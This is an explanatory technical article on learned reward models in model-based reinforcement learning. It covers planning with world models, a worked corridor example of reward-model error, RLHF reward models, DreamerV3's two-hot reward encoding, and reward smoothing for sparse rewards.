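# Learned reward models in model-based reinforcement learning

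## What is a reward model in model-based reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a reward model is a learned function that predicts how much reward an agent will receive for taking a given action in a given state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict its environment, and it uses the predictions to compare courses of action before trying any of them. The environment returns rewards only for actions the agent actually takes, so the agent needs another way to score the actions it is considering. The score can come from a formula if a designer can write one, and otherwise from a reward model trained on past experience.

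### The decision problem

Researchers state the reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A single camera frame from a moving car, used as the state, breaks this assumption because it doesn't show the car's speed.

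Authors differ over what the reward depends on. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) write it as R(s, a, s′), a function of the state, the action and the next state. Ahilan averages over the possible next states to get an expected reward for the state and action, which a learned reward model R̂(s, a) estimates. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the model should predict 1, although the agent only ever receives 0 or 10.

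A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

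The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards for an agent that follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use as the starting point for most of their algorithms:

V(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here the expectation is taken over the actions that π chooses and the resulting next states. The equation splits the value of a state into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of everything after it. A reward model estimates only the R(s, a) term.

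Model-free methods learn directly from the states and rewards the agent encounters, without learning P or R. Model-based methods use a model of the environment, which may be learned or given. According to Moerland and colleagues, the practical difference is that a model gives the agent reversible access to the environment's dynamics. In the real environment, the agent must continue from the state its last action led to, but in a model it can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions. They use the term "model-based reinforcement learning" only for methods that also store a policy or value function covering the whole state space, and they class an agent that only plans afresh at each step under "planning over a learned model". Gammelli and colleagues count both as model-based reinforcement learning. This broader definition is more convenient for discussing reward models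 because they do the same job in both cases.

### The transition model and the reward model

The agent's experience is a record of tuples (s, a, r, s′): the state it was in, what it did, what it received and where it ended up. From this record it fits two functions. The transition model P̂(s, a) predicts the next state, and the reward model R̂(s, a) predicts the reward. Together they make up the world model, although some authors use that term for the transition model alone. Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017), in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, train the pair by minimising the squared error over M recorded steps:

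transition loss = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖ P̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ ‖²

reward loss = (1/M) Σᵢ ( R̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ )²

The reward model is trained by ordinary regression, with the observed reward as the label. Training minimises the sum of the reward model's loss and the dynamics model's loss, and the two networks may share the layers that encode the state and action.

When there are only a few states, a table can replace the networks. To estimate how likely s′ is after action a in state s, the agent divides the number of times it saw that outcome by the number of times it tried that action there. It estimates the reward as the average of the rewards recorded for that state and action, which minimises the squared error. Averaging suits rewards because planning uses the expected reward. It can mislead in a transition model. If a push sends a ball left or right with equal probability, the prediction with the smallest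 squared error is that the ball stays in the middle.

Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model, but their survey concentrates on the dynamics. They regard the reward as usually easier to learn because it adds only one number to the prediction. However, the number of outputs is a weak guide to how much harm an error does. A state may have thousands of components, and a small mistake in one often does no harm, whereas the planner compares plans entirely by their predicted reward.

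### Random shooting

The simplest way to use the two models is a planner called random shooting. It works as follows.

1. Draw N sequences of H actions at random.
2. Start each sequence from the agent's present state. Feed the first action into the transition model to get a predicted next state, feed that state back in with the second action, and continue for H steps. The result is an imagined trajectory.
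3. Compute the predicted reward at every imagined step and add the rewards up, with discounting.
4. Execute the first action of the sequence with the highest total.
5. Observe the state that really follows, and go back to step 1.

In symbols, the score of a sequence is

R̂(ŝ₀, a₀) + γ R̂(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ R̂(ŝ_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)

where ŝ₀ is the true present state and every later ŝ comes out of the transition model. The reward model therefore sees a real state only once per plan. After the first step it scores states that another network has made up.

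Model predictive control is the control engineering term for planning many steps, executing one, and then planning again. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) points out that replanning from the newly observed state keeps the transition model's errors from accumulating.

Random shooting does not require a learned reward. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) paired it with a learned transition model and a reward function that encoded the task. Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva do the same in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026), and they chose the method because it has no learned component besides the transition model. If their agent fails, they know to suspect that model, whereas if the reward were learned too, either model could be at fault.

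*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) learns both the dynamics model and the reward model. Its planner generates 128 sequences of 100 actions, turns each predicted latent state (the vector in which the network makes its predictions) back into an image, and applies the reward model to the image. The agent then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence before it plans again. The sequences are only partly random, since each consists of some number of turns followed by forward moves. This restriction is useful because, with two possible actions, there are 8 sequences of three steps but more than a million of twenty, and nearly all of the long ones jitter about and go nowhere. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) criticizes random shooting for this reason, and better planners refine their sequences over several rounds instead of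 drawing them once.

### A five-cell corridor

For example, an agent might move left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the goal in cell 5. The move into cell 5 gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives −1, including a push against the wall to the left of cell 1, which leaves the agent in place. The discount factor is 0.9. Henaff and colleagues tested their planner on a similar but larger problem, using grid maps of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 cells with rewards of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle and −0.01 for every other step. They trained the models on 10,000 episodes of random movement.

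The agent in the corridor has much less to go on. Its record holds six steps:

| State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | right | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | right | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | left | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | right | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | right | +10 | 5 |

Suppose the transition model has learned the right rule for every cell. The reward model fits the record exactly, predicting +10 for moving right from cell 4 and −1 for the other five entries. The record lacks two moves, left from cell 2 and left from cell 4, so the reward model's predictions for them depend on how the network generalises. If it outputs −1 for both, every prediction is correct.

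But suppose that the network's inputs include each cell's distance from the middle of the corridor, and that the trained network uses only this distance and whether the move leads towards or away from the middle. It also matches all six recorded steps, so the training loss is zero. But it predicts +10 for moving left from cell 2 as well as for moving right from cell 4, because both moves start one cell from the middle and lead away from it. The prediction for cell 2 is wrong, while the other seven of the eight possible predictions are right.

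The agent stands in cell 2 and draws three plans of three moves each:

| Plan | Cells visited | Score, all rewards right | Score, one reward wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 3, 4, 5 | −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.20 | 6.20 |
| left, right, right | 1, 2, 3 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 | 10 − 0.9 − 0.81 = 8.29 |
| right, left, right | 3, 2, 3 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 | −2.71 |

When all the rewards are correct, the planner picks the path to the goal. The one wrong reward makes it pick the plan that starts by moving away from the goal, so the agent moves left, receives −1 and ends up in cell 1.

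Replanning at every step does not fix the problem, even though the agent knows where it is and its transition model is correct. From cell 1, the goal is four moves away, beyond the reach of a three-move plan, while the +10 that the reward model wrongly predicts is two moves away. A planner that compared all eight three-move sequences at every step would send the agent right, then left, then right again for as long as the reward model stayed the same, with a real reward of −1 for each move. Retraining on the new data can end this loop, because the record now contains the tuple (2, left, −1, 1), which contradicts the reward model's prediction. An agent that learns from a fixed record and never retrains cannot correct the error this way.

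### Reward models, value functions and judges of text

A reward model and a value function are easy to confuse because both take in a state and output a number. In cell 2 of the corridor, the reward for moving right is −1, whatever the agent does afterwards. The value of cell 2 depends on the policy. It is 6.2 if the agent always moves right, and −10 if the agent always moves left and so receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. A value function therefore goes out of date when the policy changes, while a reward model stays valid as long as the task stays the same. The two also differ in how they are trained. A reward model learns from the reward the agent observed at each recorded step. To train a value function, the agent must add up a whole run of later rewards or use its current estimate of the next state's value in their place.

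The term "reward model" has another and now more familiar use, in the training of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps in the outline that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model's scores. The reward model here takes in a prompt and a complete response and returns one score, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes it. Nobody observes a true numerical reward for a piece of text. The training data are pairs, a preferred response and a rejected one to the same prompt, and the usual loss, named after Bradley and Terry, is

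−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. That is harmless when the model only ranks two finished answers, but a planner that sums rewards over plans of different lengths needs the right zero point. In the corridor, adding 3 to every reward means each ordinary move earns 2 instead of −1. Wandering forever is then worth 20, more than the 14.33 for walking from cell 2 to the goal.

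After standard training, a language-model reward model is not a value function either, despite the title of Nikulkov's (2026) paper, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Standard training uses only the score at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and ignores the network's earlier outputs. Nikulkov tested how often models trained this way could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. Across seven base models, accuracy was between 48.0% and 60.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 83.9% to 93.5% on complete responses. Nikulkov then added two terms to the loss, which pull each earlier output towards the final score and towards the output at the next token. With them, accuracy at the halfway point reached 88.9% for the largest model, with no loss of accuracy on complete responses. The added terms have the same form as the standard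 losses for training value functions, and they can turn the reward model into one, since its outputs come to approximate the expected final score given the text so far.

Human judgement can also supply the labels for a planner's reward model. The 2022 system with 128 sequences and the driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) both learned their rewards from human feedback. The driving agent compares 15 candidate sequences, including "drive straight" and "brake", and carries out the first four actions of the one with the highest predicted return. Its reward model learns from people's preferences, as in RLHF, but the planner adds up the predicted rewards along each imagined drive, as in the corridor example.

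## Why learn the reward instead of taking it from the environment?

The environment gives rewards only for real moves, so an agent in cell 2 of the corridor has to walk to cell 4 to find out the reward for moving right from there. Getting rewards for imagined states is even harder, because many of them are latent states, and there is no way to put a robot into the situation such a vector represents and observe the reward. The environment can only supply examples, one for each real step, and a reward model has to generalise from them.

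### How many rewards a planner needs

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced PlaNet, an agent that receives only camera images and chooses its actions by planning. For each choice, PlaNet scores 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, draws another 1,000 that resemble the best of them, and continues for 10 rounds. One choice therefore takes

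1,000 sequences × 12 steps × 10 rounds = 120,000 predicted rewards.

The agent carries out the chosen action for between 2 and 8 environment steps, depending on the task, and then plans again from scratch.

A physical robot could not supply the rewards PlaNet's planner uses to choose one action. If each step took a hundredth of a second, the 120,000 steps would take 20 minutes, and somebody would have to return the robot to the same starting position 10,000 times. PlaNet's reward model is a network with two layers of 200 units. It takes the latent state as input, so the planner can score large batches of sequences without generating images.

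Some planners use far fewer candidate sequences. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) tested a budget of 366 sequences, with 150 in the first round, 120 in the second and 96 in the third. At PlaNet's 12 steps per sequence, choosing one action would still require about 4,400 rewards. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) cut PlaNet's 1,000 candidates to 128 because the other models in its comparison were too slow for the original settings. Its results for PlaNet differed from the published ones, but the smaller number of candidates may not be the reason, because it also shortened the training sequences.

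The problem does not arise if the environment is itself a program that the planner can set to any state and run forward. For comparison, Hafner and colleagues gave the same planner the true simulator in place of the learned model. With the simulator, it scored 964 on a task where an arm reaches for a target and 825 on one where a finger spins an object. PlaNet, which uses the learned model, scored 832 and 700 on these tasks after 1,000 episodes of experience. On a running task, PlaNet did slightly better, with 662 against 656. These differences reflect the combined effect of the transition model and the reward model, which the comparison does not separate. There is little need for a learned reward when planning inside a fast simulator that can be reset, and most of the interest in learned models comes from settings without one.

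### From stored rewards to learned ones

Early model-based agents stored the rewards they received. In Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in 1990 and 1991, the agent records the reward and next state for each state and action it tries. Between real steps, it picks entries from this record and updates its value estimates as if those entries had just happened. In the corridor, the entry for moving right from cell 4 contains a reward of +10 and a next state of cell 5. Suppose each update completely replaces the old estimate. Once the agent has replayed that entry, it can replay the entry for moving right from cell 3 and give that move a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 without taking another real step.

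Tables of this kind do not scale to larger problems because, as Moerland and colleagues explain, their size grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. A table of past rewards also has no entry for a state-action pair the agent has never tried. Dyna can avoid this problem by replaying only recorded pairs, but a planner that draws action sequences at random constantly encounters untried ones.

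Two well-known later methods avoided the gap by using a reward function that the designer supplied. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) fits a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction) to the dynamics and uses it to improve a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which trains five neural networks to predict the next state, each on a different resampling of the data. PETS scores a sequence of actions by simulating it 20 times with these networks, applying the reward function r(s, a) at every step, and averaging the totals.

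PETS records states, actions and next states, but not rewards, because the planner can compute the reward of any imagined state from the formula. On a task where a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" runs, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two widely used model-free algorithms. So there was good reason to think the dynamics were the part worth learning.

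Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, called reward learning an important but understudied problem. Talvitie noted that work on learning models commonly ignored the reward, or assumed it was given if the model was to be used for planning, as in a 2017 paper by Talvitie. This is reasonable when the transition model is accurate, because learning the reward is then fairly straightforward. But Talvitie objected that a flawed transition model produces states that could never occur, and even a perfect reward function may not give sensible values for them.

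A reward formula supplied by a programmer is impractical when the agent receives only camera images. Hafner and colleagues pointed out that earlier methods, including PILCO and PETS, typically assumed access to both the underlying state of the world and the reward function. In one of PlaNet's tasks, the agent must catch a ball in a cup and is rewarded only once the ball is caught. A programmer can write that rule in terms of the positions of the ball and the cup. But the agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers, and none of them is the position of the ball. The formula can't be applied to the latent state either, because the components of that state have no meaning fixed in advance.

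The simulator still computes the reward from the positions and returns it at every real step. These rewards are enough to train a reward model, which learns to distinguish latent states that correspond to a caught ball from those that don't. A designer could instead train a network to estimate the ball's position and apply the formula to the estimate, but this would need recorded positions as labels, and the estimate would have its own errors.

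Repeating actions also makes the formula awkward to use. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, PlaNet repeats each action eight times and records the sum of the eight rewards but only the last image. Its transition model predicts the situation after the eighth repeat, so a formula applied to that prediction would give only the last reward, while a reward model can learn to predict the sum.

### When the reward is the expensive part

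In biological sequence design, obtaining a single real reward can require a laboratory experiment, whereas a simulated control task provides one with almost no effort. The aim is to find a DNA or protein sequence that does some job well, such as binding to a particular molecule. In the decision problem, the state is the sequence so far and the action is the next letter to add. There is no need to learn a transition model, because adding G to ACT always gives ACTG. The reward comes only after a laboratory has made and measured the complete sequence.

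*AdaLead* (2020), a paper on search methods for this problem, notes that laboratories can now synthesise many sequences in one batch, but the work is so labour-intensive that researchers can run only a handful of rounds. There are 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters and more than a trillion of twenty, so measuring them all soon becomes impossible as they get longer.

*Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design* (Dohan, Colwell and colleagues, 2020) proposed DyNA-PPO, named after Dyna and PPO, for this setting. Between laboratory rounds, the method trains a policy on a model fitted to the measurements from earlier rounds, then uses the policy to propose the next batch of sequences. The paper calls this model a simulator, but it is only a reward model, because the transitions are already known and it has to predict only the measurement.

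With only a few rounds of data, the reward model may be too poor to learn from, so DyNA-PPO has a rule for when to use it. In each round it fits a pool of models, from simple to complex, and tests each one on measurements left out of the fitting. The test score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is a measurement, r̂ᵢ the model's prediction for it, and r̄ the average measurement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The policy practises on the average prediction of the models that pass a threshold. If none passes, it learns from the real measurements alone, as ordinary PPO would. FLEXS, an open-source package that includes a version of DyNA-PPO, sets the threshold at 0.5 by default.

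An R² of 0.5 is a fairly low bar. The typical error is then about 71% of the standard deviation of the measurements, which is small enough to tell a good sequence from a bad one much of the time but not to rank two good ones. The test also uses sequences of the kind the laboratory has already measured, whereas the policy searches for sequences that score higher than any of those, so a model can pass the test and still be wrong about the sequences the policy proposes. The laboratory limits the harm by measuring those sequences in the next round and adding the results to the training data.

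Dohan and colleagues tested the method on three problems: DNA sites where certain regulatory proteins bind, antimicrobial proteins, and the energy of Ising models (a kind of model borrowed from physics) based on protein structures. DyNA-PPO did significantly better than existing methods when it could learn a usable model and no worse when it couldn't, which is what the threshold is meant to ensure. A computer can calculate the energy of an Ising model directly, so that problem is a convenient stand-in for a laboratory, but it leaves out complications such as measurement noise.

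### Writing the reward by hand

A learned reward model is unnecessary when someone can write the reward as a formula and the model's predicted states contain the quantities the formula needs. Both conditions hold in PETS and in the corridor, where an agent planning with the hand-written reward would have gone straight to the goal.

The reward formula also makes it easy to change the task. Chua and colleagues list this as an advantage of model-based methods, since the dynamics model does not depend on the reward and can be reused for new tasks in the same environment. To make the half-cheetah run backwards, a designer could reverse the sign of the speed term and plan with the same dynamics model. An agent with a learned reward model would need to train that model on rewards for running backwards.

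*Reinforcement learning* (2024) treats the learned reward as the fallback. It says the planner in PETS needs some information about how rewards are calculated, and suggests training the dynamics model to predict rewards too if that information is missing. This preference for a known reward seems right for a robot with reliable sensors and a task such as "keep the pole upright". Learning the reward there adds a source of error and has no benefit, unless the transition model is so poor that the reward formula gives misleading scores for the model's predicted states.

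### Planning towards a goal state

Planning by distance to a goal needs neither a formula nor recorded rewards. The designer gives the agent a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions whose last predicted latent state is closest to it:

cost = distance( ẑ_H , z_goal )

Here ẑ_H is the predicted latent state after H steps and z_goal is the encoded picture.

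Several recent latent world models work this way. *Back to the Features* (2025) plans 25 actions at a time with five calls to its transition model, each covering five actions, and then computes the distance for the final state. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) searches much as PlaNet does, with 300 candidates in each of 15 rounds. In one of its tests, the plans are three actions long at four frames per second, which is less than a second of movement. The paper scores a plan by how far its total movement differs from the movement in the recorded clip. This is a reasonable test of whether the model captures the effects of actions, but it gives little evidence about longer tasks.

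The method suits tasks where the goal is to reach one particular state. It does not suit running, because a single picture of a cheetah in mid-stride does not show its speed. A distance measured only at the end of a plan also cannot penalise wasting energy or knocking something over on the way. Even when the task is only to reach a particular state, the distance has to fall as the agent makes progress, or the planner will choose the wrong plans.

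*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) shows how fragile goal-reaching can be with a world model trained without rewards. Singh tested one such latent model, LeWorldModel, in TwoRoom, an environment where a point moves around two rooms joined by a door. The developers' own trained model reached 84% of goals when they were 25 frames ahead in a recorded run and the agent had 50 steps. With goals 100 frames ahead and 150 steps, it reached 14%. In another comparison, on fifty identical episodes with the same model and planner, changing only how the goal was constructed cut success from 84% to 8%.

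The wall between the rooms may explain some of one model's failures without being the general cause. An agent may have to move away from the goal to get to the door, and Singh first found that planning worked better within a room than across rooms, by 39.1 percentage points, for goals at matched distances. But the advantage shrank to 12.7 points after a change in how the actions were scaled, and with a different trained model, planning within a room did worse by 6.4 points. All the results come from one simple environment, and Singh trained with a single random seed.

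A learned reward might not do better in TwoRoom, and Singh did not try one. If the environment gave a reward only at the goal, an accurate reward model would predict zero almost everywhere. A planner that simulates only a few steps ahead would then give every plan the same score when starting from the far room.

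## How is a reward model built and trained?

When the only reward is at the goal, a reward model that predicts zero everywhere may have a training loss only slightly higher than an accurate model's. Whether training produces an accurate model instead depends partly on the model's input, the layers it shares with the transition model, and the form of its output.

### The input: true state, predicted image or latent state

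When the environment's true state is observable, the reward model can take that state and the action as input. In the grid maps that Henaff and colleagues used, the state is a small picture with separate layers for the obstacles, the goal and the agent. A convolutional network (a type suited to images) encodes the picture and combines it with the action, and further network layers reduce the result to one number. The last layer applies a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. All the rewards in that task lie in this range, but the same network could not predict the reward of +10 in the corridor.

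When an agent has only camera images, its reward model can use either the next image generated by the world model or the latent state directly. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* compared these options on seven simulated control tasks, training every model on the same recorded data. When the transition model predicted latent states, predicting reward from the latent state scored higher on all seven tasks, for example 502 against 282 for the running cheetah. When the transition model predicted each image from earlier images, the latent state did better on four tasks and the image on three. One likely reason for the difference is that an image generated from a latent state can lose information about the reward but cannot add any.

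*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a successor to PlaNet that trains a policy on imagined trajectories instead of searching for each action. Its latent state has two parts, a running summary of the past, hₜ, and a code for the present image, zₜ. The reward predictor takes both parts but not the next action. The action that led to the present state already affects hₜ, so the model can predict the reward for arriving in a state. In the corridor, it would predict the +10 for arriving in cell 5, whereas R̂(s, a) predicts it for moving right from cell 4.

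### Sharing an encoder with the transition model

The reward model and the transition model can be separate networks when the state consists of a few numbers. With images, most of the work lies in the encoding, so the two models usually share an encoder. In DreamerV3 the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor all learn together from one loss. Part of that loss covers what the model predicts from the latent state at each step:

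prediction loss = −log p(image) − log p(reward) − log p(continue)

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to what happened. The "continue" flag is 1 until the episode ends. Without this flag, an imagined trajectory through the corridor could continue past the goal and collect rewards after the episode should have ended.

Sharing the encoder lets the reward loss influence what the latent state contains. A ball a few pixels wide hardly affects the image loss, but if catching it earns a reward, representing it helps reduce the reward loss.

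Some designs limit this influence. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4, a later agent in the same series. Its reward head (a small network attached to the shared layers) can use everything in the transition model, but the transition model can't use the reward head's inputs. The researchers also trained two variants of a pretrained world model for 30,000 further steps, one in which the reward loss also changed the transition model and one with no reward. They found no significant difference between the two. The second variant had no reward model, so the comparison is evidence only about the transition model, not about whether joint training makes the predicted rewards more accurate.

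### Three forms of output

In the simplest design, the reward model outputs a single number and is trained with squared error as the loss. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the error, so if the model predicts 0, a real reward of 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as a real reward of 1 does. Hafner and colleagues warn that large targets can make training diverge.

The model can also output a mean μ and a variance σ². MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses several networks of this kind, each of which predicts the next state and the reward together. For the reward, the loss is, up to a constant,

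(r − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the real spread of the rewards. For a reward that is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the best outputs are a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. The mean is correct, but the resulting bell curve puts about 37% of its probability on negative rewards, which never occur. The variance describes only the randomness of the rewards. Disagreement between several networks is a better guide to how uncertain the model is because of limited data.

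A distribution over bins can represent such a reward better. The bins are a fixed set of reward values, and the network outputs a probability for each one. The predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. Training becomes a classification problem in which the network learns to give the right bins a high probability. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 program for board games and Atari, was trained this way, and DreamerV3 uses this method to predict rewards.

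### DreamerV3's encoding of a reward of 10

Evenly spaced bins would either be too coarse for small rewards or fail to cover large ones. Hafner and colleagues therefore space the bins using a function called symlog and its inverse, symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) · (e^|x| − 1)

Symlog leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so that symlog(10) is 2.40 and symlog(1,000) is 6.91. The bins lie at the symexp of evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20. They are close together near zero, and the outermost are at about ±485 million.

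Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 41 bins, one for each whole number from −20 to 20. A reward of 10 then goes through these steps.

1. Find the two nearest bins. Since symlog(10) = 2.40, the reward falls between the bins at symexp(2) = 6.39 and symexp(3) = 19.09.
2. Divide a total weight of 1 between them. The lower bin gets (19.09 − 10) / (19.09 − 6.39) = 0.716 and the upper bin gets 0.284. All the other bins get 0. The name "two-hot" refers to the two non-zero weights.
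3. Compute the loss, −0.716 log p₂ − 0.284 log p₃, where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the network gives to the two bins.
4. To turn the network's output back into a reward, multiply each bin's value by its probability and add the results. If the network has learned the weights exactly, this gives 0.716 × 6.39 + 0.284 × 19.09, which is 10 apart from rounding.

The gradient for each raw output of the network is the predicted probability minus the target weight, and it is never larger than 1. A reward of 10,000 therefore cannot produce a larger gradient than a reward of 10 can.

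A simpler method is to predict symlog(r) as a single number with squared error and apply symexp to the result. This works for a reward that is always the same, but it underestimates rewards that vary. For the reward that is 10 one time in ten, the average of symlog(r) is 0.24, and symexp(0.24) is only 0.27, although the expected reward is 1. With two-hot targets, the average target has a weight of 0.9 on the bin at 0, 0.072 on the bin at 6.39 and 0.028 on the bin at 19.09, and the weighted sum of these bins is the correct prediction, 1. Hafner and colleagues recommend the two-hot loss for this kind of noisy target.

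They also set the last layer of the reward predictor to zero before training, because random starting weights sometimes produced large predicted rewards that delayed learning. With zero weights, every bin has the same probability, and since the bins are symmetric about zero, the predicted reward is 0. The outermost bins are so large that rounding errors could still make the computed prediction nonzero, so the code adds up the positive and negative bins separately, from smallest to largest, before combining them.

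Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, removing one technique at a time. The two-hot loss ranked third in importance, behind the loss that trains the transition model and a method of rescaling returns. But DreamerV3 uses the two-hot loss for both the reward predictor and the value function, so the experiment does not isolate its effect on the reward predictor.

### Why reward models miss sparse rewards

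The two-hot loss addresses the size of rewards but not their rarity. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones and found that DreamerV3 often failed to predict sparse rewards at all. It missed most of them in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, even though Crafter is deterministic and, according to the paper, fully observable.

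Squared error can penalize a reward model more for predicting a reward at slightly the wrong time than for not predicting it at all. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the only reward is 1 at step 5. A model that predicts this reward at step 6 instead has an error of 1 at both steps, so its total squared error is 2. A model that predicts zero throughout has a total squared error of only 1.

However, a model can achieve a lower squared error than it would by predicting zero at every step. If it can't tell whether a reward of 1 will come at step 5 or step 6, its best prediction is 0.5 at both, which gives a total error of 0.5, compared with 1 for predicting zero. This advantage shrinks as the timing becomes less certain. If the reward is equally likely at any of ten steps, the best prediction is 0.1 at every step, and the total error is 0.9. A network may take a long time to learn something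 that improves its loss so little.

The timing of the reward is often unclear from the images. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a robot arm pushes a block into a bin and receives the reward when the block first touches the bin. The camera does not show the exact moment of contact, so the frames just before and after the reward look almost the same.

Lee and colleagues tried absolute error, squared error and the two-hot loss on a simulated desk task, and sparse rewards remained hard to predict with all three. This is expected, since the two-hot loss, like the other two, penalises a confident prediction at the wrong step.

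### Smoothing the rewards

DreamSmooth changes the training data and leaves the reward model as it is. After each episode, it replaces every reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃ₜ = f₋L · rₜ₋L + … + f₀ · rₜ + … + f_L · rₜ₊L

The weights f sum to 1, so the total reward stays the same, apart from small effects at the ends of an episode. The agent stores the smoothed rewards and never learns from the originals. The change takes one line of code.

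Lee and colleagues tested three sets of weights. Uniform smoothing spreads each reward evenly over nine steps: the step where it occurred and four on either side. Gaussian smoothing uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps. Exponential smoothing spreads the reward over its original step and later ones. In their code, each smoothed reward is about 0.3 times the previous smoothed reward plus 0.7 times the present reward, so a single reward of 1 becomes 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on over successive steps.

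Uniform smoothing has this effect on the ten-step example:

| Prediction | Squared error, original reward | Squared error, smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 2 | 0.025 |
| Zero throughout | 1 | 0.111 |

With the smoothed reward, the loss for a late prediction is less than a quarter of the loss for predicting zero at every step. In a longer episode, the prediction could be up to four steps early or late and still have a lower loss than predicting all zeros.

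Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change the best policy if it uses only past rewards and corrects for discounting, and if the state contains the full history. Gaussian and uniform smoothing also use future rewards, so part of the reward arrives before the event that earns it. The size of that part depends on what the agent does next, so the reward model must also predict the agent's behaviour. Lee and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same in this case too, because each complete trajectory keeps the same total reward, but they do not claim the same guarantee.

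They tested DreamSmooth on four main tasks:

- **RoboDesk:** a simulated robot arm puts a block in a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button, in that order.
- **Hand:** a simulated robotic hand turns a block to a series of orientations.
- **Earthmoving:** a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them in a truck.
- **Crafter:** the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water or mining a diamond.

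RoboDesk and Hand give small rewards for progress at every step, plus 300 for each completed subtask. The rewards are therefore not purely sparse, but the large ones are rare.

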